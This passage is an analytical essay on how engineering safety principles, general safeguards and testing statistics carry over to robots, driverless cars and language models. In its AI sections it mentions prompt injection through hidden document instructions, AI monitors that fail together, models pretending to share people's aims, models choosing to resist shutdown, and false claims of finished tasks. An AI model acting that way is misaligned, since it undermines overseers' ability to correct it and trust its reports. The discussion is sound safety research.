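Engineers build protections into their designs that can help no matter what has gone wrong, like the tow trucks in Washington State. Hansson argues that they do so partly to guard against failures whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate, including ones nobody has thought of. If such protections work, a designer can make a system safer without foreseeing how it will fail.

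### Four principles of safe design

Hansson describes four principles that engineers use in many fields:

- Inherently safe design removes a danger instead of containing it. A builder who uses fireproof materials does not have to rely on keeping temperatures low.
- A safety factor is the ratio between the load a design can bear and the load that engineers expect it to meet. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 should hold twice its greatest expected load.
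- Negative feedback shuts a system down when a part fails or the operator loses control, as a dead man's handle does on a train.
- Safety barriers are separate measures in a chain, so that each can still work if the ones before it fail. Early barriers prevent an accident, later ones limit the damage, and rescue services come last.

*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 principles from the engineering literature into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards.

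All this might seem to be just a way of making known failures less likely. Hansson uses safety factors to show that it is more than that. In structural mechanics, a safety factor is supposed to compensate for five sources of failure:

1. loads higher than the engineers foresaw
2. materials worse than they foresaw
3. an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
4. failure mechanisms that nobody knows about
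5. human error, for example in the design

Engineers can often describe loads and materials with probabilities, but they may have too little data to choose between two distributions that give similar probabilities for typical materials and very different ones for exceptionally weak materials. Mistaken theories, unknown mechanisms and human errors are harder to deal with, because engineers cannot easily include in a calculation the possibility that the calculation is wrong. But a bridge with extra strength may survive some of these problems anyway.

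Sweden's plan for storing nuclear waste uses barriers for the same reason. Engineers would seal the waste in copper canisters, surround the canisters with clay and bury them deep in rock. They would not need all these layers to meet the usual standards of probabilistic risk analysis, which estimates how likely each kind of failure is. But if a canister failed for a reason missing from the calculations, the clay might still hold the radioactive material.

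### Lifeboats for an unsinkable ship

The Titanic's hull had sixteen watertight compartments, and four of them could flood without danger. People therefore believed the ship was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. About 1,500 people died when it sank in 1912.

Hansson imagines a shipbuilder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis finds an extremely low probability of sinking. An economist then calculates that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they are expected to save, and that the money would save many more lives elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should still install the lifeboats, because the calculations may be wrong and a sinking without lifeboats would be disastrous.

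Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the same point as a formula. Let X be a catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind a risk estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. A risk analysis gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. Suppose too that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the analysis. If these numbers applied to Hansson's ship, the cost per life saved would fall from $1,000 million to about $1 million.

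A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw in an argument is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. A second, independent analysis makes a hidden flaw less likely to matter, but no argument can fully account for its own errors.

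The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and the result depends on it just as much. An engineer therefore cannot use the formula to calculate exactly how many lifeboats to install. The formula also doesn't justify a safeguard against every tiny risk. Ord and colleagues apply it to dangers such as a billion deaths, and note that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire would not deserve the same attention.

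### Adding general measures to the model

A lifeboat is an example of a general measure, one that reduces harm from many causes at once. The simple model of residual harm had no such measures. It can include one if g stands for the share of harm that remains after the measure has taken effect:

R = g [ Σ (1 − cᵢ) rᵢ + Σ uⱼ ]

With 95% control of its foreseen hazards, the hypothetical machine still caused 14.5 harms per million hours. Adding a general measure that halves harm from every source (g = 0.5) lowers this to 7.25, whereas raising control to 99% lowers it only to 10.9.

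The result depends on how much of the harm is unforeseen. The table shows the same calculation for four machines that, without controls, would each cause 100 harms per million hours.

| Unforeseen harms out of 100 | Total with 95% control | Total with 99% control | Total with 95% control and a measure that halves all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.95 | 1.99 | 2.98 |
| 3 | 7.85 | 3.97 | 3.93 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 10.9 | 7.25 |
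| 30 | 33.5 | 30.7 | 16.75 |

The general measure does better once unforeseen hazards account for about 3% of the harm. A designer who cannot estimate this share can still judge whether it probably exceeds 3%. It probably does for a new kind of machine in a busy street, but it may not for a lift whose design has been in use for decades.

The model makes general measures look better than they are by assuming that they reduce all harms equally. In practice, g varies between hazards, and nobody can know its value for a hazard nobody has thought of.

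### Limits that work whatever the cause

Many of the limits that designers can put on automated systems reduce the harm from an accident, whatever its cause. Halving a delivery robot's speed cuts its energy in any collision to a quarter, because kinetic energy depends on the square of the speed. Limiting a robot arm's force restricts how hard it can press against someone, whether a sensor has failed or a worker has reached into the wrong place.

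Software designers can limit a system's permissions, spending and reach. An AI agent with read-only access to a company's files cannot delete them, even if it misunderstands a request or follows an instruction that an attacker hid in a document. If it pays from an account with $100 and no credit, it cannot spend more than $100. If a company first releases a new system to a thousand people, it limits how many users a fault can affect before anyone notices it.

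Reversibility works similarly. If a program keeps deleted files for 30 days, people can recover from a wrong deletion whatever caused it, provided they notice in time.

Some of these limits increase assured safety as well as actual safety. The owner of the $100 account can justifiably claim in advance that the agent will not overspend, without listing the ways it might try to. This suggests that assured safety does not require anyone to foresee a system's behaviour in detail. But the owner's claim holds only if the agent cannot raise its own limit, and it doesn't cover other ways of losing money, such as telling a customer the wrong price.

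### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that societies in general rely too much on preventing specific harms. In April 1979, soon after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he argued in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, against letting people try something new only if they can guarantee that nothing will go wrong (Wildavsky, 1979). People make technology safer by learning from their errors, and such a rule would also stop them from learning. He was sure that the steam engine would not have passed this test.

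Aaron Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means preventing harm before it occurs, from resilience, which means overcoming unexpected difficulties once they arise. In *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article, he and Adam Wildavsky wrote that anticipation works only if people know what harm to expect, how probable it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires much less prediction because it relies on general resources, such as wealth, knowledge, energy and communication, which people can use to solve problems they did not foresee.

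For example, Wildavsky wanted the United States to use several sources of energy so that it could cope if any one of them failed. Solar power might suffer from a change in the climate, and nuclear power might turn out too dangerous or expensive. A country with both would not have to predict which problem would arise.

Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, reviews Wildavsky's 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, which gives a rule for choosing between anticipation and resilience. Anticipation is better only when people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it. Otherwise, Wildavsky recommends relying more on resilience, because trying to prevent failures may do more harm than good. He also proposes a "rule of sacrifice", under which a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks. For instance, a market economy adapts because individual firms can fail.

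Short accepts that some risks are necessary for long-term safety but thinks Wildavsky goes too far. The people who suffer from an error are often not those who benefit from the lesson. Government monitoring of public health, which is a form of anticipation, has also helped discover hazards that trial and error might have missed. And some damage may become irreversible before anyone can learn from the error.

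In 1979 Wildavsky wrote that the choice was a matter of balance. He thought people should guard against the most likely or most dangerous harms and deal with the rest as they arose, because relying on resilience for everything would overwhelm their capacity to respond. General measures can help strike this balance by limiting harm, which makes trial and error practical. For example, a taxi company can learn from its cars' mistakes with much less damage at walking pace in a car park than on a motorway.

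### Van de Poel's meta-values

Learning from errors is harder if the system is changing too. van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, a chapter on the philosophy of engineering, lists three reasons why technologies have consequences that nobody intended:

- The developers did not take enough care to look for them.
- The developers could not reasonably have known about them.
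- The consequences depended on events or choices that had not happened yet, which van de Poel calls indeterminacy.

Ignorance and indeterminacy are especially likely with AI systems that adapt to their surroundings, because their behaviour depends on what happens to them after release. Many ethical guidelines for AI ask designers to build in values such as fairness. Van de Poel supports this but argues that it mainly makes designers more careful, which does not help with consequences they could not have known about.

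The chapter therefore proposes meta-values, which restrict how a system may change. They include monitorability, reversibility, adaptability, transparency and accountability. People should be able to see how the system is changing, understand why, and undo the changes. The system could, for example, store earlier versions of itself so that its operators can return to one that worked. Designers would have to build in the meta-values so firmly that the system could not lose them as it changed. Fairness is not on the list because people's idea of it varies between situations and may change over time.

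Van de Poel also wants designers to leave room for people to intervene in ways that nobody planned. Engineers often restrict how people can use a system, for good reasons. For example, a chainsaw may have a lock-out switch that makes the user hold it with both hands, which greatly reduces the risk of cutting off a hand. Van de Poel thinks this switch is worth the loss of freedom. But a system that people can use in only one way is harder to adapt when something unexpected happens. Because more room for intervention also allows more misuse, van de Poel recommends deciding case by case.

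These proposals make a system easier to correct, but they don't undo its effects. Restoring an earlier version of a medical program does not help a patient who has already taken the wrong drug. Van de Poel accepts this and asks only for the system's own changes to be reversible. Stored versions are also little use if the system has stayed the same but its surroundings have become more dangerous. Systems that don't change therefore need some other general measure, such as a limit on what they can do.

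### Barriers that fail together

General measures work best in combination, but only if they do not all fail at the same time. Suppose an accident can happen only when three barriers fail together, and each fails once in every 100 times that someone needs it. If the failures are independent, all three fail once in a million times:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Often they are not independent. Three pumps in the same basement may all stop in one flood, and three AI monitors built on the same language model may all overlook the same kind of attack. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call these common-cause failures, meaning single events that affect several parts or functions of a system. Engineers usually estimate their effect with the β-factor model, which the safety standard IEC 61508 also uses. It assumes that a fraction β of each barrier's failures are common to all the barriers.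 If each barrier fails with probability p, the probability that all n of them fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With three barriers, p = 0.01 and β = 0.05, this gives about 0.0005. So if only 5% of failures have a common cause, all three barriers fail together about 500 times as often as they would if they were independent.

Adding a fourth barrier of the same kind hardly changes the result, because it shares their weakness. In this model, adding barriers can never make failure more than 20 times rarer than it would be with one. Halving β, however, would almost halve the probability of failure. The designer should therefore look for a barrier that works differently from the others, but this requires some foresight about what might make them fail together. The value of β is also uncertain if the shared cause is something nobody has thought of.

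Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine this problem in methods for making AI systems behave as people want. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if they were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures coincided perfectly. Dung and Mai compare seven methods and seven conditions in which a method might fail. Three of the methods are relatively cheap: training a model on human ratings, training it on ratings by another AI system, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Five of the seven conditions threaten all three of these methods:

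- The model's abilities grow very great or increase suddenly.
- Early in training, the model learns to pretend that it shares people's aims.
- Further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely.
- Judging its answers is not much easier than producing them.
- It behaves well in training but carries over the wrong lesson to new situations.

Dung and Mai find that debate and representation engineering make a better combination. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, so that each can expose the other's errors. In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and change them. Only the last condition on the list seems to threaten both methods. But Dung and Mai know of no state-of-the-art language model trained using debate, and they describe their analysis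 as exploratory. It relies on theoretical arguments about where methods might fail. They did not measure how often methods fail together, and methods that share a weakness can still fail on different occasions.

### Safeguards that cause accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that adding safeguards can make some systems more dangerous. He developed his theory after the accident at Three Mile Island, and *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains it. The theory concerns systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part rapidly affects others, so people have little time to respond.

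If a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures can combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because he thought they were inevitable in such systems. Adding a safeguard also adds parts and connections, and may encourage people to take more risks. Perrow concluded that nobody should build such a system if its accidents could be extremely serious.

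The Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan is one of his examples. Its builders had installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 the piece broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the reactor's core melted.

Dulac and colleagues agree that redundancy (adding spare parts or backup systems) can have this effect, but they reply that engineers have other ways to make a system safer, many of which make it simpler. A manufacturer can replace a dangerous substance with a harmless one, or shape electrical connectors so that the wrong ones do not fit together. Air traffic controllers make their system less tightly coupled by dividing the sky into sectors, restricting how aircraft pass from one to the next, and keeping aircraft far enough apart for someone to correct a mistake.

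Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. Other researchers had cited air traffic control and aircraft carriers as examples of such systems that organisations run with very few accidents. Dulac and colleagues think these examples support Perrow, because both systems are fairly simple and loosely coupled. His theory is therefore useful as advice to simplify a system, even if accidents are not as inevitable as he thought.

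This advice favours general measures that add little complexity, such as a spending limit, over those that add a lot, such as a second AI system that judges every action of the first. Van de Poel cites Perrow in a similar argument against giving AI systems the ability to reason about ethics so that they can limit their own behaviour. This ability would make the systems more complex, which might lead to more unintended consequences.

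Even simple safety measures, such as lifeboats, can be dangerous. After the Titanic sank, Congress passed a law that required ships to carry more of them. Smithsonian magazine's *The Eastland Disaster Killed More Passengers Than the Titanic and the Lusitania* describes the Eastland, a Great Lakes steamer designed to carry six lifeboats. By July 1915 it had 11, along with 37 life rafts that weighed about 1,100 pounds each, and most of this equipment was on the upper decks. On July 24 the ship rolled over in the Chicago River while still tied to the dock, too quickly for anyone to launch the lifeboats, and 844 people died.

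The Eastland was already unstable and had nearly capsized in 1904, but the historian George Hilton concluded that the new safety equipment had made a badly designed ship top-heavy. People could have foreseen this. During the debate over the law, the general manager of a shipping company had warned that the extra weight could make some Great Lakes vessels capsize, but nobody tested how it affected the Eastland. Lochbaum reports in *What is the “Eastland Phenomena”?* that well-meant changes to the emergency cooling systems of nuclear plants have also made them less safe.

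The model can allow for such effects by adding a term a for the harm that the measure itself causes:

R = g [ Σ (1 − cᵢ) rᵢ + Σ uⱼ ] + a

For the machine with 14.5 harms per million hours, a measure that halves them is worthwhile only if it causes fewer than 7.25 new ones. A designer therefore needs to look for hazards in the measure itself, which is usually a much smaller job than finding every hazard in the system. The Eastland's owners could test whether the ship was stable with 37 rafts on board without knowing every possible cause of a shipwreck.

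### How much foresight a general measure needs

Somebody still has to foresee a kind of harm before choosing a general measure against it. Dulac and colleagues point out that a designer can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of a sinking. But the designer has to know that ships sink and people drown. The Eastland's lifeboats didn't help because they were meant for a ship that sinks slowly enough for people to board them.

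Hansson notes that a safety factor, too, is usually meant for a particular mechanism. Engineers may set one factor to stop a beam from bending permanently and another to stop it from cracking under repeated small loads. Designing a bridge to carry twice its expected load does not protect people who fall while climbing on its arches, or a boat hit by a stone dropped from the bridge. A designer who thinks only about whether the bridge will collapse may miss these dangers.

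The argument for a limit on safety therefore holds only in a weak form, since the designer still needs some idea of the harm, but that idea can be very general. To limit a robot's speed, a designer only has to foresee that the robot might hit someone, not why, when or how often.

Wildavsky's resilience requires even less foresight. When the Eastland rolled over, people on the riverbank threw in boards, ladders and wooden chicken crates for the passengers to hold on to. Helen Repa, a nurse, arranged for a department store to send 500 blankets to the hospital and stopped passing cars to take the less badly injured home. Nobody had provided these things for a shipwreck, but they helped because a busy city had them nearby and people were free to use them in new ways. Even so, hundreds of passengers drowned 20 feet from the dock, and some of the crates knocked out people in the water. General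 resources can reduce the harm from an event nobody prepared for, but a stable ship would have protected the passengers much better.

### The cost in usefulness

A general measure restricts useful behaviour along with harmful behaviour. A spending limit of $100 stops an agent from wasting $500 on the wrong plane ticket, but it also stops the agent from buying the right one at that price. The owner can raise the limit or approve large purchases individually, but a higher limit allows larger losses, and a person who approves purchases takes time and makes mistakes.

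Comparing machines by harm per hour can hide this drawback. If the hypothetical machine runs at half speed and causes 7.25 harms per million hours instead of 14.5, it needs twice as many hours to do the same work, so it causes just as many harms per parcel delivered or floor cleaned. Judged by harm per task, a speed limit is worthwhile only if it reduces harm per hour by a larger proportion than it reduces work per hour. It may well do so for collisions, since halving the speed removes three quarters of the kinetic energy, but not for a robot that blocks wheelchair users on the pavement and now does so for twice as long.

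Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, including any loss of performance. For example, AI systems limited to the capabilities of 2010 could not cause a catastrophe, but developers would have strong reasons to ignore a proposal to build only those. The tax also affects how well barriers work together. In Dung and Mai's comparison, the methods with a low safety tax share the most weaknesses, while the two methods with the fewest weaknesses have a much higher tax. One is iterated amplification, in which a person breaks each difficult task into easier parts for AI systems. The other is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions but would not pursue goals. It might avoid many of the dangers of an AI agent, but it would not do an agent's work, such as booking flights or repairing software.

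## How far failure rates can be known before release

Speed limits and spending limits make a system less useful, so a designer wants to know how much harm it would do without them. One way to find out is to run the system and count its failures. The designer might argue that showing the system seldom does harm is enough to justify releasing it, even if nobody can predict the next harm, just as an insurer need not know which houses will burn.

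Counting the harms in a test of the whole machine has an advantage over listing hazards, because the count includes harm from every cause. In the simple model of residual harm, nobody could quantify the unforeseen hazards before release, but the test does not require this. If the hypothetical machine causes 29 harms in two million hours of realistic testing, its designer can estimate a rate of 14.5 per million hours without knowing how many of the 29 came from listed hazards.

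A failure rate estimated from testing can support a claim about assured safety only if the test was long enough and resembled real use. The designer cannot learn from the estimate how to make the machine safer.

### The rule of three

Suppose a delivery robot completes 1,000 test trips without a collision. Its collision rate may still be above zero. If the chance of a collision on each trip is p, and the trips are independent, the chance of completing n trips without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high value of p would make such a clean record very unlikely. To find the highest value that is still plausible, set the chance of a clean record to 5%:

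(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a robot completes n test trips without a collision, the 95% upper confidence bound on its collision rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 such trips, the designer can claim with 95% confidence that the robot collides on fewer than 0.3% of trips. The 3 becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence and 0.7 for 50% confidence. A single collision during the test raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

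The 95% means that a robot that collided on 0.3% of trips would have at least one collision in about 95% of such tests. The probability that this particular robot has a collision rate below 0.3% also depends on what the designer knew about it before the test, so it need not be 95%.

The rule assumes that the test trips are a fair sample of the trips the robot will make, that somebody notices every collision, and that nobody changes the robot afterwards. A thousand trips on dry pavements give no bound on the collision rate on icy ones.

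### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation authorities allowed each dangerous failure in an aircraft's controls to occur at most once in a billion flying hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure is this rare would take three billion flying hours without one, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours. The table shows how long engineers would expect to wait for the first failure if they tested several copies at once.

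| Copies under test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Systems of this kind were so expensive that engineers could rarely test more than ten copies.

As a shortcut, engineers could fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement so far. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first six measurements. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the wait would range from about 45,000 to 680,000 years.

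Another shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and they fail independently, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each, joint failures were far more common than independence would allow. As with safety barriers that share a weakness, the system's reliability depends on how often the versions fail together. Engineers cannot measure this for very reliable versions without the same impossibly long test. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, and engineers who concluded that the versions fail independently would overestimate the system's reliability several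 hundredfold.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for programs that rarely receive input. If a program receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could expect to complete the required testing in 16 days. A flight control program handles ten or more inputs every second, so testers cannot process inputs much faster than they arrive in real use, and this adds to the difficulty caused by the rarity of failures.

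Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence changes. If somebody starts with no information about a program and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

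When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run without failure for 1,000 hours has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, testers would first have to observe a billion hours without failure.

A strong prior belief could make up for a shorter test, but somebody would have to justify the belief. Littlewood and Strigini considered several grounds for one. If a company's methods have succeeded on all of its n earlier products, and nothing else is known, the chance that they will succeed on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that chance is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the new product falls short. Mathematical proofs apply to a description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Combining different kinds of evidence raises confidence, but not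 by the several orders of magnitude needed.

Debugging also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from one command and control system, running the program almost 12 times as long increased its average time between failures less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

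A target of one failure in a billion hours still seems reasonable. According to Littlewood and Strigini, it gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. These figures imply that the fleet would fly about 100 million hours in that time. By the rule of three, even a perfect record over the fleet's working life would support only an upper bound on the failure rate 30 times higher than the target. The aircraft might therefore be as safe as the authorities require without anyone ever being able to demonstrate it from flight records alone.

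Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still considered the argument valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, but the results might still be unreliable, because a simulator may differ from the real surroundings and the program that judges whether each output is correct may be wrong. They also corrected readers who thought they had proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing somebody can pay for. Where the evidence falls short, they had recommended either not using the system or openly setting a less demanding requirement, at least at first, and treating this as a decision about acceptable risk.

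### Driverless miles

Road accidents are much more common than one in a billion hours, so testing should work better for cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much testing would be needed. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

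That figure is a minimum, because it assumes no deaths at all. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to be involved in about 96 deaths to estimate its death rate to within 20%. At the human rate this means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports other estimates, including RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement on human drivers and Mobileye's figure of 30 billion for a 99.9% improvement. It criticises these calculations for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. Testing for less serious events takes far fewer miles. Human drivers report about 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without such an event would be enough.

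Since then, one company has driven the distance. Waymo lists about 271 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Kind of crash | Fewer than human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
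| Causing any injury | 841 | 82% |
| Setting off an airbag | 357 | 82% |
| Causing serious injury or death | 55 | 95% |

The company announced the first of these figures in September 2026, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The last row implies that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes and that Waymo's cars had about three. If the human benchmark is right, chance cannot explain a gap that large. Independent researchers also found that the cars crashed less often than people, but by a smaller margin. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for the cars and 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million miles.

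The record is good evidence that these cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same kinds of street, but much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even a fleet with no deaths would therefore only just have shown that it was no worse than average, and any death in a crash that another driver caused would count against it too.

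Waymo's figures also cannot be extended to other conditions. Quartz (2026) notes that analysts consider the data limited because they come only from urban roads that the company had mapped in advance. An earlier version of the figures used benchmarks for surface streets, so good results there do not show how the cars behave on freeways. Potter reported that California barred the cars from its freeways in November 2026. Software changes raise a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a faulty repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to rule this out seemed to be another long run without failures.

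Above all, the company collected these miles after it had put the cars on public roads, so nobody had this evidence before the first car drove without a person at the wheel. In an earlier study of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues call their assessment retrospective. The company can use a record from some streets to forecast the next million miles on similar streets, and so extend the service in steps, each supported by the one before.

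### From tested queries to untested ones

With language models, rare failures are more likely to matter and easier to study. They are more likely to matter because a developer may test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions every day.

Suppose each query has a one in a million chance of making a model give dangerous instructions. With n independent queries, the chance of at least one such answer is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ:

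| Queries | Chance of at least one dangerous answer |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

If a system answers one query in a million dangerously, a developer who tests 1,000 queries will almost certainly find no failures, although users will almost certainly get a dangerous answer within the first ten million queries. By the rule of three, that test result is compatible with any failure rate up to 0.3%, which is 3,000 times the true rate.

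Rare failures are easier to study because a developer can learn more from a query than whether it failed once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query makes a model produce a given behaviour. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. Sending the request once will probably produce a refusal, but a developer can estimate the chance of compliance by sending it many times, or calculate that chance from the model itself.

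Elicitation probabilities vary a great deal between queries, and much of the danger comes from the few worst. Jones and colleagues therefore tried to forecast the worst query in a large set from the worst ones in a small set. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that for many kinds of data, the upper end of the distribution has a simple shape. In the case Jones and colleagues assume, it gives

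−ln Q(n) ≈ C n^(−α)

where C and α are constants. They fit the two constants to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and use the same curve for larger n.

Suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of one in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and the worst in a thousand has one of 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in queries has multiplied the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be about −2.7 for 10,000 queries and −1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then succeed about once in 60 attempts, although no query in the test succeeded more than once in 10,000.

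To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to get instructions for making it. They then forecast risk from small samples of these queries and compared the forecasts with the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that modelled all the queries instead of only the worst.

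Even a forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is coarse, because if the forecast is one in 1,000, the truth may be one in 100. Some forecasts missed by much more. The average error in forecasting the worst query was 1.7 powers of ten, so the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average, though most of the probabilities involved were tiny. For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one exact sentence containing the dangerous information, which takes less computation than checking every possible wording. In a smaller test, they sampled full answers and looked for a telling keyword, and they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

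The method also worked on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model before a user's conversation begins. They asked the model multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept a change that would shut it down temporarily. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had yet produced the misaligned choice.

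These forecasts reach lower failure rates than the rule of three because they assume a shape for the curve. Butler and Finelli warned against such assumptions, since a model that fits failures well at measurable rates may be wrong at rates too low to measure. Jones and colleagues checked their curve only on query sets up to 1,000 times larger than the test set. They think it would extend to billions of queries, and they may be right, but a small error in the slope causes a larger forecasting error the further the curve is extended. They also assumed that test queries and real ones come from the same source, whereas people who want to misuse a model change their queries when the first ones fail.

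### Simulating a release

Developers can avoid inventing queries by using real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how a team at OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of conversations that people had with the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each conversation off just after one of the user's messages.
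3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use automated graders to count how often the replies misbehave, and treat this rate as the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The sample can include situations no tester would have thought of, because it does not depend on anyone's ideas about what might go wrong. The team also searched the simulated replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on its list.

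Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment, and nine were mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task when the model had not. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. They made the forecasts for earlier releases in retrospect.

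The simulation was good at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. The team compared it with a standard test made of prompts that had caused trouble before. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times (92%) and the standard test seven times (54%). Three of the standard test's six misses concerned extremist content, where it had found no failures in either the old or the new model and so could not predict a change. Over all 20 categories, including those the standard test did not cover, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of changes this large.

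The predicted rates also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones, measured on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others, so a forecast only has to put the common ones high and the rare ones low. Calculated from the rates that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for the assumption that nothing has changed since the previous model.

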